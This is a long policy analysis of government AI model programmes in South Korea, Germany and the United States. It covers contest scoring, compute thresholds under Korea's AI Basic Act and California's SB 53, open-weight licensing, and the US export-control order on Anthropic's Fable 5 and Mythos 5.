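Naver passed the licence test, and Ryu accepted that the open-source components carried no licensing problem. Lee Sung-yup, a professor at Korea University, told Weekly Kyunghyang that an open component would not suit a sovereign model if its owner could change the terms or start charging. His concern is fair for the next version of an encoder, but Alibaba can't withdraw a permissive licence from weights Naver already has.

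Naver was therefore in no danger of losing its encoders, but it did not know exactly what Alibaba had trained them on, and it had not shown that it could build a replacement. The ministry had good reason to care whether Naver could build one, because the project exists to teach Korean companies how to train models. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was a small share of the model. The ministry did not consider this defence because Naver sent it after the evaluation had begun.

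The all-or-nothing penalty is harder to defend. The ministry could have deducted points for the borrowed component, and it said afterwards that it would consider grading models by how much of the training the team had done itself. ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비* (2026) reports that Ryu also conceded that some criteria were unsettled when the project began. Naver could have avoided the dispute by asking in advance whether it could use the encoders, but the ministry says Naver never asked.

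The Korean rule covers only dependence on foreign weights. It excludes any model that starts from them, an approach Singapore uses deliberately, but a team can train on Nvidia chips with Nvidia's software and still count as independent.

### The replacement and the second evaluation

The ministry now had one place to fill and invited the eliminated companies to apply again. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all said they were not considering it, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026), and many in the industry thought the risk of a second public defeat outweighed the benefits. Only Motif and another start-up, Trillion Labs, applied. Motif won the place in February, six months after the ministry had rejected it. Government support for the other companies had risen to the equivalent of 768 B200 chips, and Motif received the same.

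All four teams submitted new models for the second evaluation. The ministry announced on 18 August that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced and Motif had been eliminated. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, which the ministry published on 27 August after the other teams agreed. The figures below come from Kim (2026), *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

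| Component (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean state benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

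The international index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from around the world and combines the results into one score. Motif's model scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said this put Motif tenth worldwide and ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China. But the experts and both groups of users scored Motif lowest, and the user scores alone put it about five points behind SK Telecom.

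Motif argued that ordinary users may have favoured famous companies, because they could have known whose model they were rating. The ministry had checked the panels for conflicts of interest and balanced the public panel by age and sex, but neither step removes a preference for familiar names. A blind test would have been a simple way to remove the doubt. Ryu attributed the result to Motif's model being less usable and less widely applicable. SK Telecom had already deployed its model on a large scale and Upstage's was built into the internet portal Daum, which a young start-up would have struggled to match.

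The choice of scale also affected the result. The ministry converted the index directly, so 47 out of 100 became 11.9 out of 25. Because no model was near 100, much of the range went unused and Motif's lead was small. If the ministry had given the best team the full 25 points and the others a proportional share, LG would have come last with 77.6 and Motif would have survived with 78.9. If all five components are rescaled this way, Motif is last again, but only by about half a point. The ranking is weak evidence that one team is worse than another, since it changes with the conversion formula.

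There was also a dispute about the index. *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* (서, 2026) reports that in July an American data company, AfterQuery, approached contestants with data and methods that it said could raise their scores on particular benchmarks. Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting in the models. Critics in the industry replied that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which cannot reveal how the developer trained the model. The surviving companies want benchmarks to count for less in the last round, which would also benefit them.

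### What the teams have released

Korea's open-release policy has led to the public release of several very large models. SK Telecom (2025) introduced A.X K1, its first-stage model, with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time. The company released it under Apache 2.0. Upstage used a modified Apache licence that requires users to credit it, and LG wrote its own licence for its first K-EXAONE model. Motif promised in February to publish its weights, code and optimisation libraries for commercial use.

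The second-stage models are larger still. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, whose weights are public, has 750 billion. At one byte per weight, the LG model's weights alone take up 750 gigabytes, roughly the whole memory of four B200 chips. LG found that many developers could not run it, so in November it opened free online access to an improved version, K-EXAONE 2.5. These users reach the model through LG's servers, as they would a closed model.

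LG says that version 2.5 improved by more than 70 per cent on average across 24 benchmarks in eight weeks. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate office software, LG put it at 74.6, just behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (74.9) and ahead of GLM-5.3 (71.6), another Chinese open-weight model (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge*, 2026). 이 (2026) is more sceptical in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, because LG ran the tests itself, Flash is DeepSeek's lighter model, and GLM-5.3 still beat LG on three of the four published tests of agent work. The new version also supports only Korean and English, while its predecessor supported ten languages.

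Independent results from December look much worse. ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分* reports that on 2 December Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 14 on the Artificial Analysis index, A.X K2 scored 9 and LG's K-EXAONE scored 8. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 66, and Amazon's first open-weight model scored 38. Artificial Analysis had replaced the version of the index it used in August, so A.X K2's fall from 35 to 9 does not mean the model got worse.

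The change of index shows why a target of 95 per cent means little on its own. On an easy benchmark, a model with 90 points reaches about 95 per cent of the score of one with 95 points. The same two models may score much further apart on a harder test, and A.X K2's score in December was 14 per cent of the leader's. Neither percentage measures how useful a model is to a Korean hospital or factory.

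The government made a similar claim about "AI for Everyone", a free public service due to launch on 15 December 2026, saying it performs at 90 per cent of the level of paid foreign services. It did not publish the models, tests or methods behind the figure. The service still matters to Korean developers because it gives them customers. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT lead the three consortia that run it. Each must use its own Korean-trained models for at least half of the service and other Korean companies' models for at least another 30 per cent. Foreign models can make up the rest, but without state funding.

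### From one contest to two programmes

By the summer of 2026 the ministry doubted that the contest could produce a frontier model. In May and June it had consulted about ten experts from leading AI companies, who reportedly agreed that Korea needed investment on a completely different scale. Ryu said the gap with the best foreign models had widened since Anthropic's Mythos appeared in April. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reported in August that officials had become sceptical about dividing chips among several teams and might concentrate on one large model.

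At the end of September it was unclear whether the last round would happen (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In early October the ministry decided to keep the contest and add a separate programme for frontier models, to which the government's draft budget gives 4.7 trillion won. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that 3.85 trillion of this would pay for chips, and that the National Assembly still had to review the budget. The 4.7 trillion won is more than 20 times the support announced for the five original teams.

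The three remaining teams each have about 1,000 B200 chips for the second half of 2026. The ministry plans to choose two finalists in February 2027, two months later than it had planned in January, and will offer them the first chance to join the frontier programme. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that this programme should begin in March. Companies complained that the changes were confusing. Ryu answered that the application guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend its support.

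### The AI Basic Act

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a week after the first evaluation. Article 32 imposes safety duties on developers of very large AI systems, and its decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. The ministry applies the duties only to systems that also use the most advanced techniques and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, run a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

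None of the contest models is likely to reach the threshold. By the usual formula, training A.X K1 on 15 trillion tokens would take

6 × 33 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about a thirtieth of the threshold. A team that ran 1,000 B200 chips at 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak would need more than three and a half years to reach 10²⁶. The frontier programme could get there much faster. A cluster of 50,000 H100-class chips, which its budget could probably buy, would need a little over two months.

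The Act has no equivalent of the EU's exemption for open-weight models. A developer above the threshold has the same safety duties whether it publishes the weights or sells access. Below the threshold, developers have no documentation duties from which an open licence could exempt them. Neither Act specifies how a developer should handle an incident involving a copy of its model that it does not control.

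The Act's penalties are mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If a company breaches the safety duties, the ministry first orders it to correct the problem or stop, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The Act also requires companies that offer generative AI services to tell users that they are using generative AI and to label the output. These requirements will affect a service such as AI for Everyone long before the rules on very large models affect anyone. For the teams in the contest, the ministry's power to cut off their chips is a much stronger incentive than the Act.

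### Repeated elimination or one early choice

Germany's SPRIND contest, which narrows from ten teams to six and then three, is the closest European equivalent. Over its 24 months, the most it can pay out is

(10 × €3m) + (6 × €8m) + (3 × €15.5m) = €30m + €48m + €46.5m = €124.5m

An international jury decides after each stage who continues. SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026) invites teams from across Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, and excludes proposals that only improve existing designs. Korea tells its teams what to build and measures them against existing models, while SPRIND is backing methods that may not yet work.

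SPRIND's published conditions do not require winners to release weights, data or code. The state takes no shares in return for the funding, and SPRIND wants companies that can later raise private capital, so a winner might well keep its model closed. The contest is therefore more a way to support industry than to produce public models.

On SPRIND's figures, if every team receives the maximum, €45 million, or 36 per cent of the budget, will go to teams that do not finish. The four that leave after the first stage will have received €12 million in total, and the three that leave after the second will have received €33 million. In return, SPRIND gets ten approaches tested before it commits most of its money. A finalist receives five times as much in the last stage as in the first, whereas a Korean team's chip allowance has only doubled.

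Korea's experience gives two good reasons to accept this drawback. Motif lost in August 2025, when the ministry was judging proposals, but a year later its model had the highest international score of the four, so the proposals were evidently a poor guide. And if the ministry had funded only Naver Cloud from the start, as many would have expected, it would have learned about the borrowed encoders after spending the money. The Commission has no similar contest through which to check Domyn.

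Korea could not have reached the frontier on this budget with any number of teams. One team's 1,000 B200s can deliver about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, roughly what EUROPA gets in a year. Pooling the chips of all three teams would give 4 × 10²⁵, still about a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model that was already more than a year old. The usual objection, that dividing chips among several teams keeps them all small, therefore has some truth, but less than Korean officials have suggested.

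The stronger objection is that frequent eliminations reward what a model can do on the day of the test. LG said its August results were modest because it had first made its model much larger, a necessary step towards the frontier. Its AutomationBench score then rose from 16.9 to 74.6 in eight weeks. LG measured this itself, but even half the improvement would suggest that the August ranking depended heavily on timing. Teams that know this have a reason to avoid slow, risky work and concentrate on what the judges will see.

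Elimination can also waste what a team has learned. The experts quoted by 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, want the state to help eliminated teams continue their work. Open release partly helps because other developers can build on an eliminated team's weights, but it does less for the team's staff, who need computers and salaries.

A first round with several teams therefore looks worth its cost, particularly where a government has no experience of judging AI developers. Later eliminations need larger gaps between scores than Korea has had so far. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG finished within 1.6 points of each other in August, and in February one of them will lose both its chips and its priority for a programme worth 4.7 trillion won.

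## The United States: federal open-model programmes and state laws

Federal agencies in the United States mostly work with developers that find their own computing. This costs taxpayers less than South Korea's approach but gives the agencies less control, since South Korea's ministry supplied its contestants with chips and could take them away. The National Science Foundation has made a large grant to Ai2, a non-profit. The Department of Energy is building a model with one start-up, Arcee AI, and has an agreement with another, Reflection AI. The legal duties of developers that release very large models come mainly from state law, especially California's.

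### A grant for fully open science models

NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science. Ai2 leads the project, and some of the money goes to research teams at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Hawaii at Hilo. The first planned uses are finding new materials, predicting what proteins do and studying the weaknesses of language models.

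NSF's share comes from its Mid-Scale Research Infrastructure programme, which pays for projects that are too big for an ordinary research grant and too small to be a national facility. Institutions submit proposals, and NSF has experts review them. Ai2 therefore won its money in competition with other kinds of scientific infrastructure, and nobody compared its plan with another AI developer's plan for an open model.

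NSF promised a "fully open suite" of models, the strongest commitment to openness in any of the federal programmes. Ai2 has a record of keeping such promises. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, along with the training data, code and intermediate versions. It is unclear how much of that work the new grant paid for. The models are far from the frontier, but they give scientists access to training data, which stronger models don't come with.

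Federal grants also carry a political risk. FedScoop's *NSF, NVIDIA partner to support development of open AI models for science* reports that NSF had cancelled hundreds of grants earlier in 2025 because their subjects, such as misinformation and environmental justice, no longer matched the administration's priorities. For now, the administration favours open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended supporting them, and the White House presented the Ai2 award as a step in carrying out the plan.

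### Genesis-Science-1: a company trains, the laboratories teach

The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy runs it through its 17 national laboratories. On 7 August 2026 the department opened a branch for open-weight models, the Genesis Open Models Initiative (Department of Energy, 2026). Its first model will be Genesis-Science-1, which the department and Arcee AI, an American company that trains open-weight models from scratch, announced on 22 July.

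Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) sets out who does what. Arcee secures the computing, selects the training data, trains the model, builds the software environment it works in, and releases it. The laboratories supply experimental data, simulation output, run logs and research software. Their scientists define the tasks, design the tests and judge the results. The department must clear each item for release before Arcee can train on it.

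The laboratories' contribution is valuable because published papers describe the experiments that worked, so text collected from the web contains little about the routine problems of research. Genesis-Science-1 will train in "workbenches" that reproduce a job as a scientist might inherit it, with ageing Fortran code, a simulation that stopped halfway and conflicting logs. To succeed, the model must take the job from plan to report, recover when a tool fails, and leave a record that another researcher can check. People approve any decision about safety, security, publication or the use of computing time.

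The Department of Energy (2026) also runs a website where universities, companies and non-profits can offer scientific text, datasets, tests or expert time. Applicants describe what they have and state the terms on which others may use it. The department reviews each offer for scientific fit, rights and handling, the availability of experts, and technical integration before selecting contributors. Those selected get early access to evaluate the model and are credited in the technical report.

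Applications to supply text for the main training run closed on 14 August, and the chosen contributors had to deliver it by 28 August. Arcee AI planned to release the finished model before the end of the year (*Genesis-Science-1*, 2026). That left about four months after delivery, so much of the new material probably went into the later stages of training. The department expects to accept further contributions every three months, but most of those can only help later models.

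Arcee describes the model as being in the trillion-parameter class and building on the next generation of its Trinity models. The largest Trinity model so far has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time. If Genesis-Science-1 keeps that proportion, it will have about 33 billion active parameters, and training it on 20 trillion tokens would take

6 × 33 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

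That is less than half the EU's systemic-risk threshold, in spite of the enormous parameter count.

Arcee has promised to publish the weights, a technical report, and some of the workbenches and demonstrations. In its announcements, it has not named a licence or committed to publishing the training data. Publishing all the data would be difficult because contributors keep ownership and set their own terms. Genesis-Science-1 is therefore likely to be open-weight but not fully open. The department asks other companies that offer models to the initiative for "transparent provenance", which could mean anything from a list of sources to the full dataset.

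The department mainly wants its laboratories to have their own copies of the model weights. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory may need to keep one version for years, adapt it to a narrow field and run it without depending on an outside service. An open-weight model meets all of these needs even if its training data is not released. Arcee had not released the model by October, so there is no evidence yet on whether workbench training makes a model better at science.

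### Reflection AI: an agreement before a model

Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, agreed on 22 May 2026 to provide the national laboratories with models that they can adapt to their own data. In return, Reflection will use the Department of Energy's computing while working on Genesis research projects, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, argued that scientists need full access to a model to understand and change it.

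Reflection had not yet released a frontier model when it signed its agreement with the Department of Energy. By contrast, the European Commission required entrants for its prize to have experience with models above 100 billion parameters. Hansen, in *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission*, reports that the agreement is a memorandum of understanding. Such memoranda usually record what the two sides intend and don't commit either to spend money. Neither Reflection nor the department answered Hansen's questions about the agreement.

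Reflection announced Beam on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October under Apache 2.0. Beam handles only text and has 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, reports that the release included compressed versions that run on fewer chips, code templates for fine-tuning, and tools for measuring how a modification changes the model's abilities and safeguards. Reflection did not release the training data, which included licensed proprietary datasets.

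Beam is a respectable first model, but not a leading one. In Reflection's own tests, it was about level with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with about 1.5 times as many parameters. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, Beam scored 80.1, against 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). Reflection also claimed that Beam uses a third to a quarter as much computing as GLM-5.2 to answer a question, but Mynavi notes that this is an estimate from parameter and token counts, not a measurement. On the independent Artificial Analysis index, Beam scored 30, which was tenth among open-weight models and 16 points behind the leader, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro (FutureSearch's *Reflection AI forecast* (2026)).

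Beam's training also shows how the usual formula can mislead. Reflection trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But it then used 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Those chips peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35 per cent utilisation, that stage alone would have taken

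10,500 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 2.4 million seconds × 0.35 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Reinforcement learning usually leaves chips idle for longer than ordinary training does, so the real figure is probably lower. If the chips ran at a tenth of peak speed, the total for both stages would be just under 10²⁵. Beam could therefore be on either side of the EU's threshold, although an estimate based only on tokens would have put it well below. Reflection needs its own records to know which side Beam is on.

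Reflection rented the chips itself, in a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceX. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates the rent at roughly $150 million a month, about as much as NSF and Nvidia are together giving Ai2 for its whole project. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice.

### Competition, negotiation and what the public can demand

The Department of Energy runs open competitions, but mainly for research teams that will use AI rather than companies that will build the models. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the department received thousands of applications for one Genesis funding round and made 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions. By 8 October the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

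The model developers joined through negotiation. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the first 24 organisations to sign memoranda had either replied to a request for information or already had projects with the department or its laboratories. A request for information lets companies put themselves forward, but the department does not have to rank the replies or explain why it picked one. Reflection joined later. The department announced Arcee as a partner before inviting other companies to offer models.

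There is a decent case for negotiating. Neither partnership appears to be exclusive, and the department says it is still accepting partners for the open-model initiative. If a company pays for its own training run and fails, taxpayers lose little. Much of the support also goes to the government. The Department of Energy (2026) said in July that the members of its Genesis consortium had committed more than $800 million in computing, cloud services, access to models, expertise and cash.

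The laboratories still give up things that are worth a good deal to a small developer, though: scientists' time, unpublished run logs, the chance to train on problems that no competitor has seen, and a public association with 17 national laboratories. The department could publish a short list of criteria at almost no cost, which would let other companies see whether they could offer more.

The public's rights to a model depend on how its developer was funded. Federal grant rules generally give the agency a royalty-free right to use and publish work produced under an award, so NSF could insist on openness even if Ai2 no longer wanted it. In a partnership where the company pays for the computing, the public has only the rights the agreement provides. Anyone can request the agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department may withhold trade secrets and confidential business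 information.

The department has the most leverage before it hands over its data. It could make access conditional on a named licence that meets the open-source definition, a full account of the training sources, and a test of a deliberately modified version of the model before release. These conditions would cost Arcee little compared with the training run. A demand for the complete dataset would be harder to meet, and might drive away contributors who will share their material only on limited terms.

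Even a good agreement covers only the models it names. Nobody can take back Beam's weights, but Reflection can stop publishing the weights of new models, and its plans may depend on its owners. FutureSearch relays a press report from October that Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or buy it. Nvidia already pays for half of Ai2's project. A country that relied on these two developers for its open models would depend heavily on Nvidia's willingness to keep funding them, even though every part of the arrangement is American.

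### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Korea's AI Basic Act uses the same figure. A developer is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

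Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a short report on each new frontier model by the time of its release, covering the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks from its models or silence employees who warn about them.

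A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it measures and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased weights and uses outside assessors. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

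SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights. The security provisions apply to unreleased weights, so choosing to publish weights does not violate them. The law does not ban any release. A company could publish the weights of a dangerous model if it had described its approach honestly and followed its own framework.

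One definition in California's law matters to open-weight developers. When assessing its model's risks, a developer may disregard information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. Availability from Kimi K3 would not be enough. The rule therefore avoids the weakness of the EU Code's security exemption, under which each careless release can lower the standard for the next.

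SB 53 has no exemption for universities either. A private university with a large hospital can easily have revenue above $500 million, so if it trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would probably count as a large developer even if the model earned nothing. California also has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for people who modify someone else's model. The FLOP count includes fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model, so it's unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tuned a published frontier model would become a frontier developer.

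### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed it in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws use thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers must publish their safety approach and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the developers, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

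The 2025 version would have been much harder on developers releasing open weights. It prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company selling access to its model could have pointed to its filters and monitoring, but a company publishing weights would have had to show that the model was safe without them. That version also set the threshold for a large developer at $100 million in training spending and exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research.

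Illinois's SB 315 is aimed at the same small group of developers. Its notable provision is a compulsory outside audit, which neither California nor New York requires. For an open-weight developer, the timing of an audit matters more than its frequency. An annual audit can catch a company that has stopped following its safety plan, but if it takes place after the company has published a model's weights, it can improve only the next model.

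Probably none of these duties apply to Beam or Genesis-Science-1. Even the higher estimate of Beam's training compute is about a quarter of 10²⁶ operations, and Reflection's revenue is tiny. The state laws are written for companies with several times the computing power of any open-model partner the federal government has chosen so far.

### Can federal law override the states?

Congress can override state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed other agencies to pressure states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so developers have to comply with the state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

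Companies could raise serious arguments in the lawsuits, such as that forced publication of their safety views violates the First Amendment, or that California is regulating business in other states. Open weights make the second argument more interesting, because a developer in Texas that uploads a file cannot reliably keep Californians from downloading it. But SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which courts tend to accept more readily than a ban, and it already lets California accept a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own.

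FutureSearch reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised an exemption for American open-weight models from federal security reviews before release. If that is right, a state disclosure law may be the only American rule that applies to a very large open model when it is published.

### A non-profit above the threshold

Suppose that a non-profit with $60 million a year in revenue, mostly grants, trains an open-weight model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on chips donated by a foundation and a cloud company. At 35 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 96 million H100-hours, or 200 days on 20,000 chips. At two dollars per chip-hour, the donated computing would be worth about $190 million, more than the budget of Ai2's project.

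The non-profit is a frontier developer in California but not a large one. Its duties under SB 53 are as follows.

| Duty | Applies to the non-profit? |
|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on the model at release | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Let employees report dangers | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No |
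| Publish summaries of its risk assessments | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| Pay fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |

The state's civil penalties apply only to large developers (last row), so the non-profit would have the legal duties in the first four rows but face hardly any direct sanction for breaching them. Employees who suffered retaliation could still sue.

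If a technology company with more than $500 million in revenue controlled the non-profit, the company would be an affiliate, so its revenue would count and all eight rows would apply. Donating chips doesn't give the cloud company control, so its revenue wouldn't count unless it also got a say in running the non-profit.

The main duties in New York's amended law would not apply to the non-profit either, because they depend on the same revenue figure. The 2025 version valued computing at market prices, so it would probably have covered the non-profit, as $190 million is well above $100 million. Amending the law to match California's thresholds therefore created a gap for developers with rich donors and little revenue.

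The EU's rules would be much stricter. The model was trained with twelve times the computing power at which the Commission presumes systemic risk, and the AI Act's duties for such models apply regardless of the developer's revenue. If the American non-profit offered the weights for download in the EU, it would have to meet all of these duties, whatever licence it used.

A revenue threshold makes sense for most purposes, since it spares small companies the cost of lawyers and evaluators. But revenue is a poor measure of an open-weight model's reach, because anyone can use the model and it earns little or nothing directly. The agency or foundation that supplies the computing could therefore make a published safety framework and pre-release tests a condition of support. A project with $190 million for computing should be able to afford evaluators.

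### The open-weights letter and its critics

Arcee and Reflection signed the letter of 24 July 2026 in which Microsoft and many other companies defended open weights. An early copy on Nvidia's website lists 25 signatories, including Meta. A later copy on Microsoft's website lists more than 200, including Google and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed. Neither copy lists Anthropic.

The signatories argue that the world will judge American leadership by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that spreads into every part of the economy, not by one frontier model. They compare open weights to open-source software, which now underlies most of the internet and much of the US military's computing. They ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defend distillation,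 training one model on another's output, as a normal technique that lawmakers should not confuse with theft.

Some evidence supports the claim about influence. Most national models built on foreign weights use American ones, usually Llama. The government also treats open models as an export. The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026) reports that Reflection took part in a US-brokered deal to build AI infrastructure in South Korea, and that officials are planning more such deals to stop Chinese alternatives from spreading.

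But developers abroad tend to switch to whichever open weights are best. Llama has lost its lead, and the top open-weight models in the autumn of 2026 were Chinese. Beam ranked tenth, which won't win over many developers in Jakarta or Nairobi. Open weights also give their country of origin less influence than a service does, because nobody can withdraw them. Foreign governments want open weights for that reason, so the signatories cannot promise customers full control and also promise Washington much lasting leverage. The more durable influence probably comes from chips and software, and Nvidia gains that influence whether a customer runs an American model or a Chinese one.

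The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, but argue that closed models can also fail or leak, and that outside researchers who can examine a model will find its weaknesses sooner.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that the benefits of open-source software don't carry over neatly to very capable models. Software maintainers can usually fix a bug that a volunteer finds, and users can install the fix, but there may be no fix when someone finds a way to strip a model's safeguards. Seger and colleagues suggested that developers could get many of the same benefits by releasing models in stages and giving researchers special access.

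Transparency is also a stronger argument for fully open models than for the models that most signatories publish. An engineer can read a program's source code and see what it will do, but nobody can yet do this reliably with billions of weights, so researchers need the training data as well. Arcee concedes that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, sandboxing, audits and disciplined operation by whoever runs its Genesis-Science-1 model.

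The sharpest disagreement is about when the government should act. The signatories, who warn against relying on closed models, want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a closed model, because its developer can change it after the first demonstrated harm. With open weights, a regulator that waits for proof can restrict only the next release, so the case for testing before publication is stronger for open models than for closed ones.

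## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: can export controls reach published weights?

In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to bar foreigners from two closed models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, although no one had shown that they had caused real harm. Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The order was easy to carry out because the company ran the models on its own servers. It is much less clear what the same law can do about weights that a developer has published or plans to publish.

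### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

An executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary system for checking such models. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early (S&P Global, 2026). The order disclaims any licensing of models (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models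 being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. From then on the company needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country or to give any foreign person access, even one living in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening and kept its other models online.

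Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. They take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

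On 26 June, Lutnick partially reversed the order, writing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed under the order. On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models but reserved the right to reconsider. In return, according to Frenkel and Swanson of the *New York Times*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future ones, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 went back online on 1 July.

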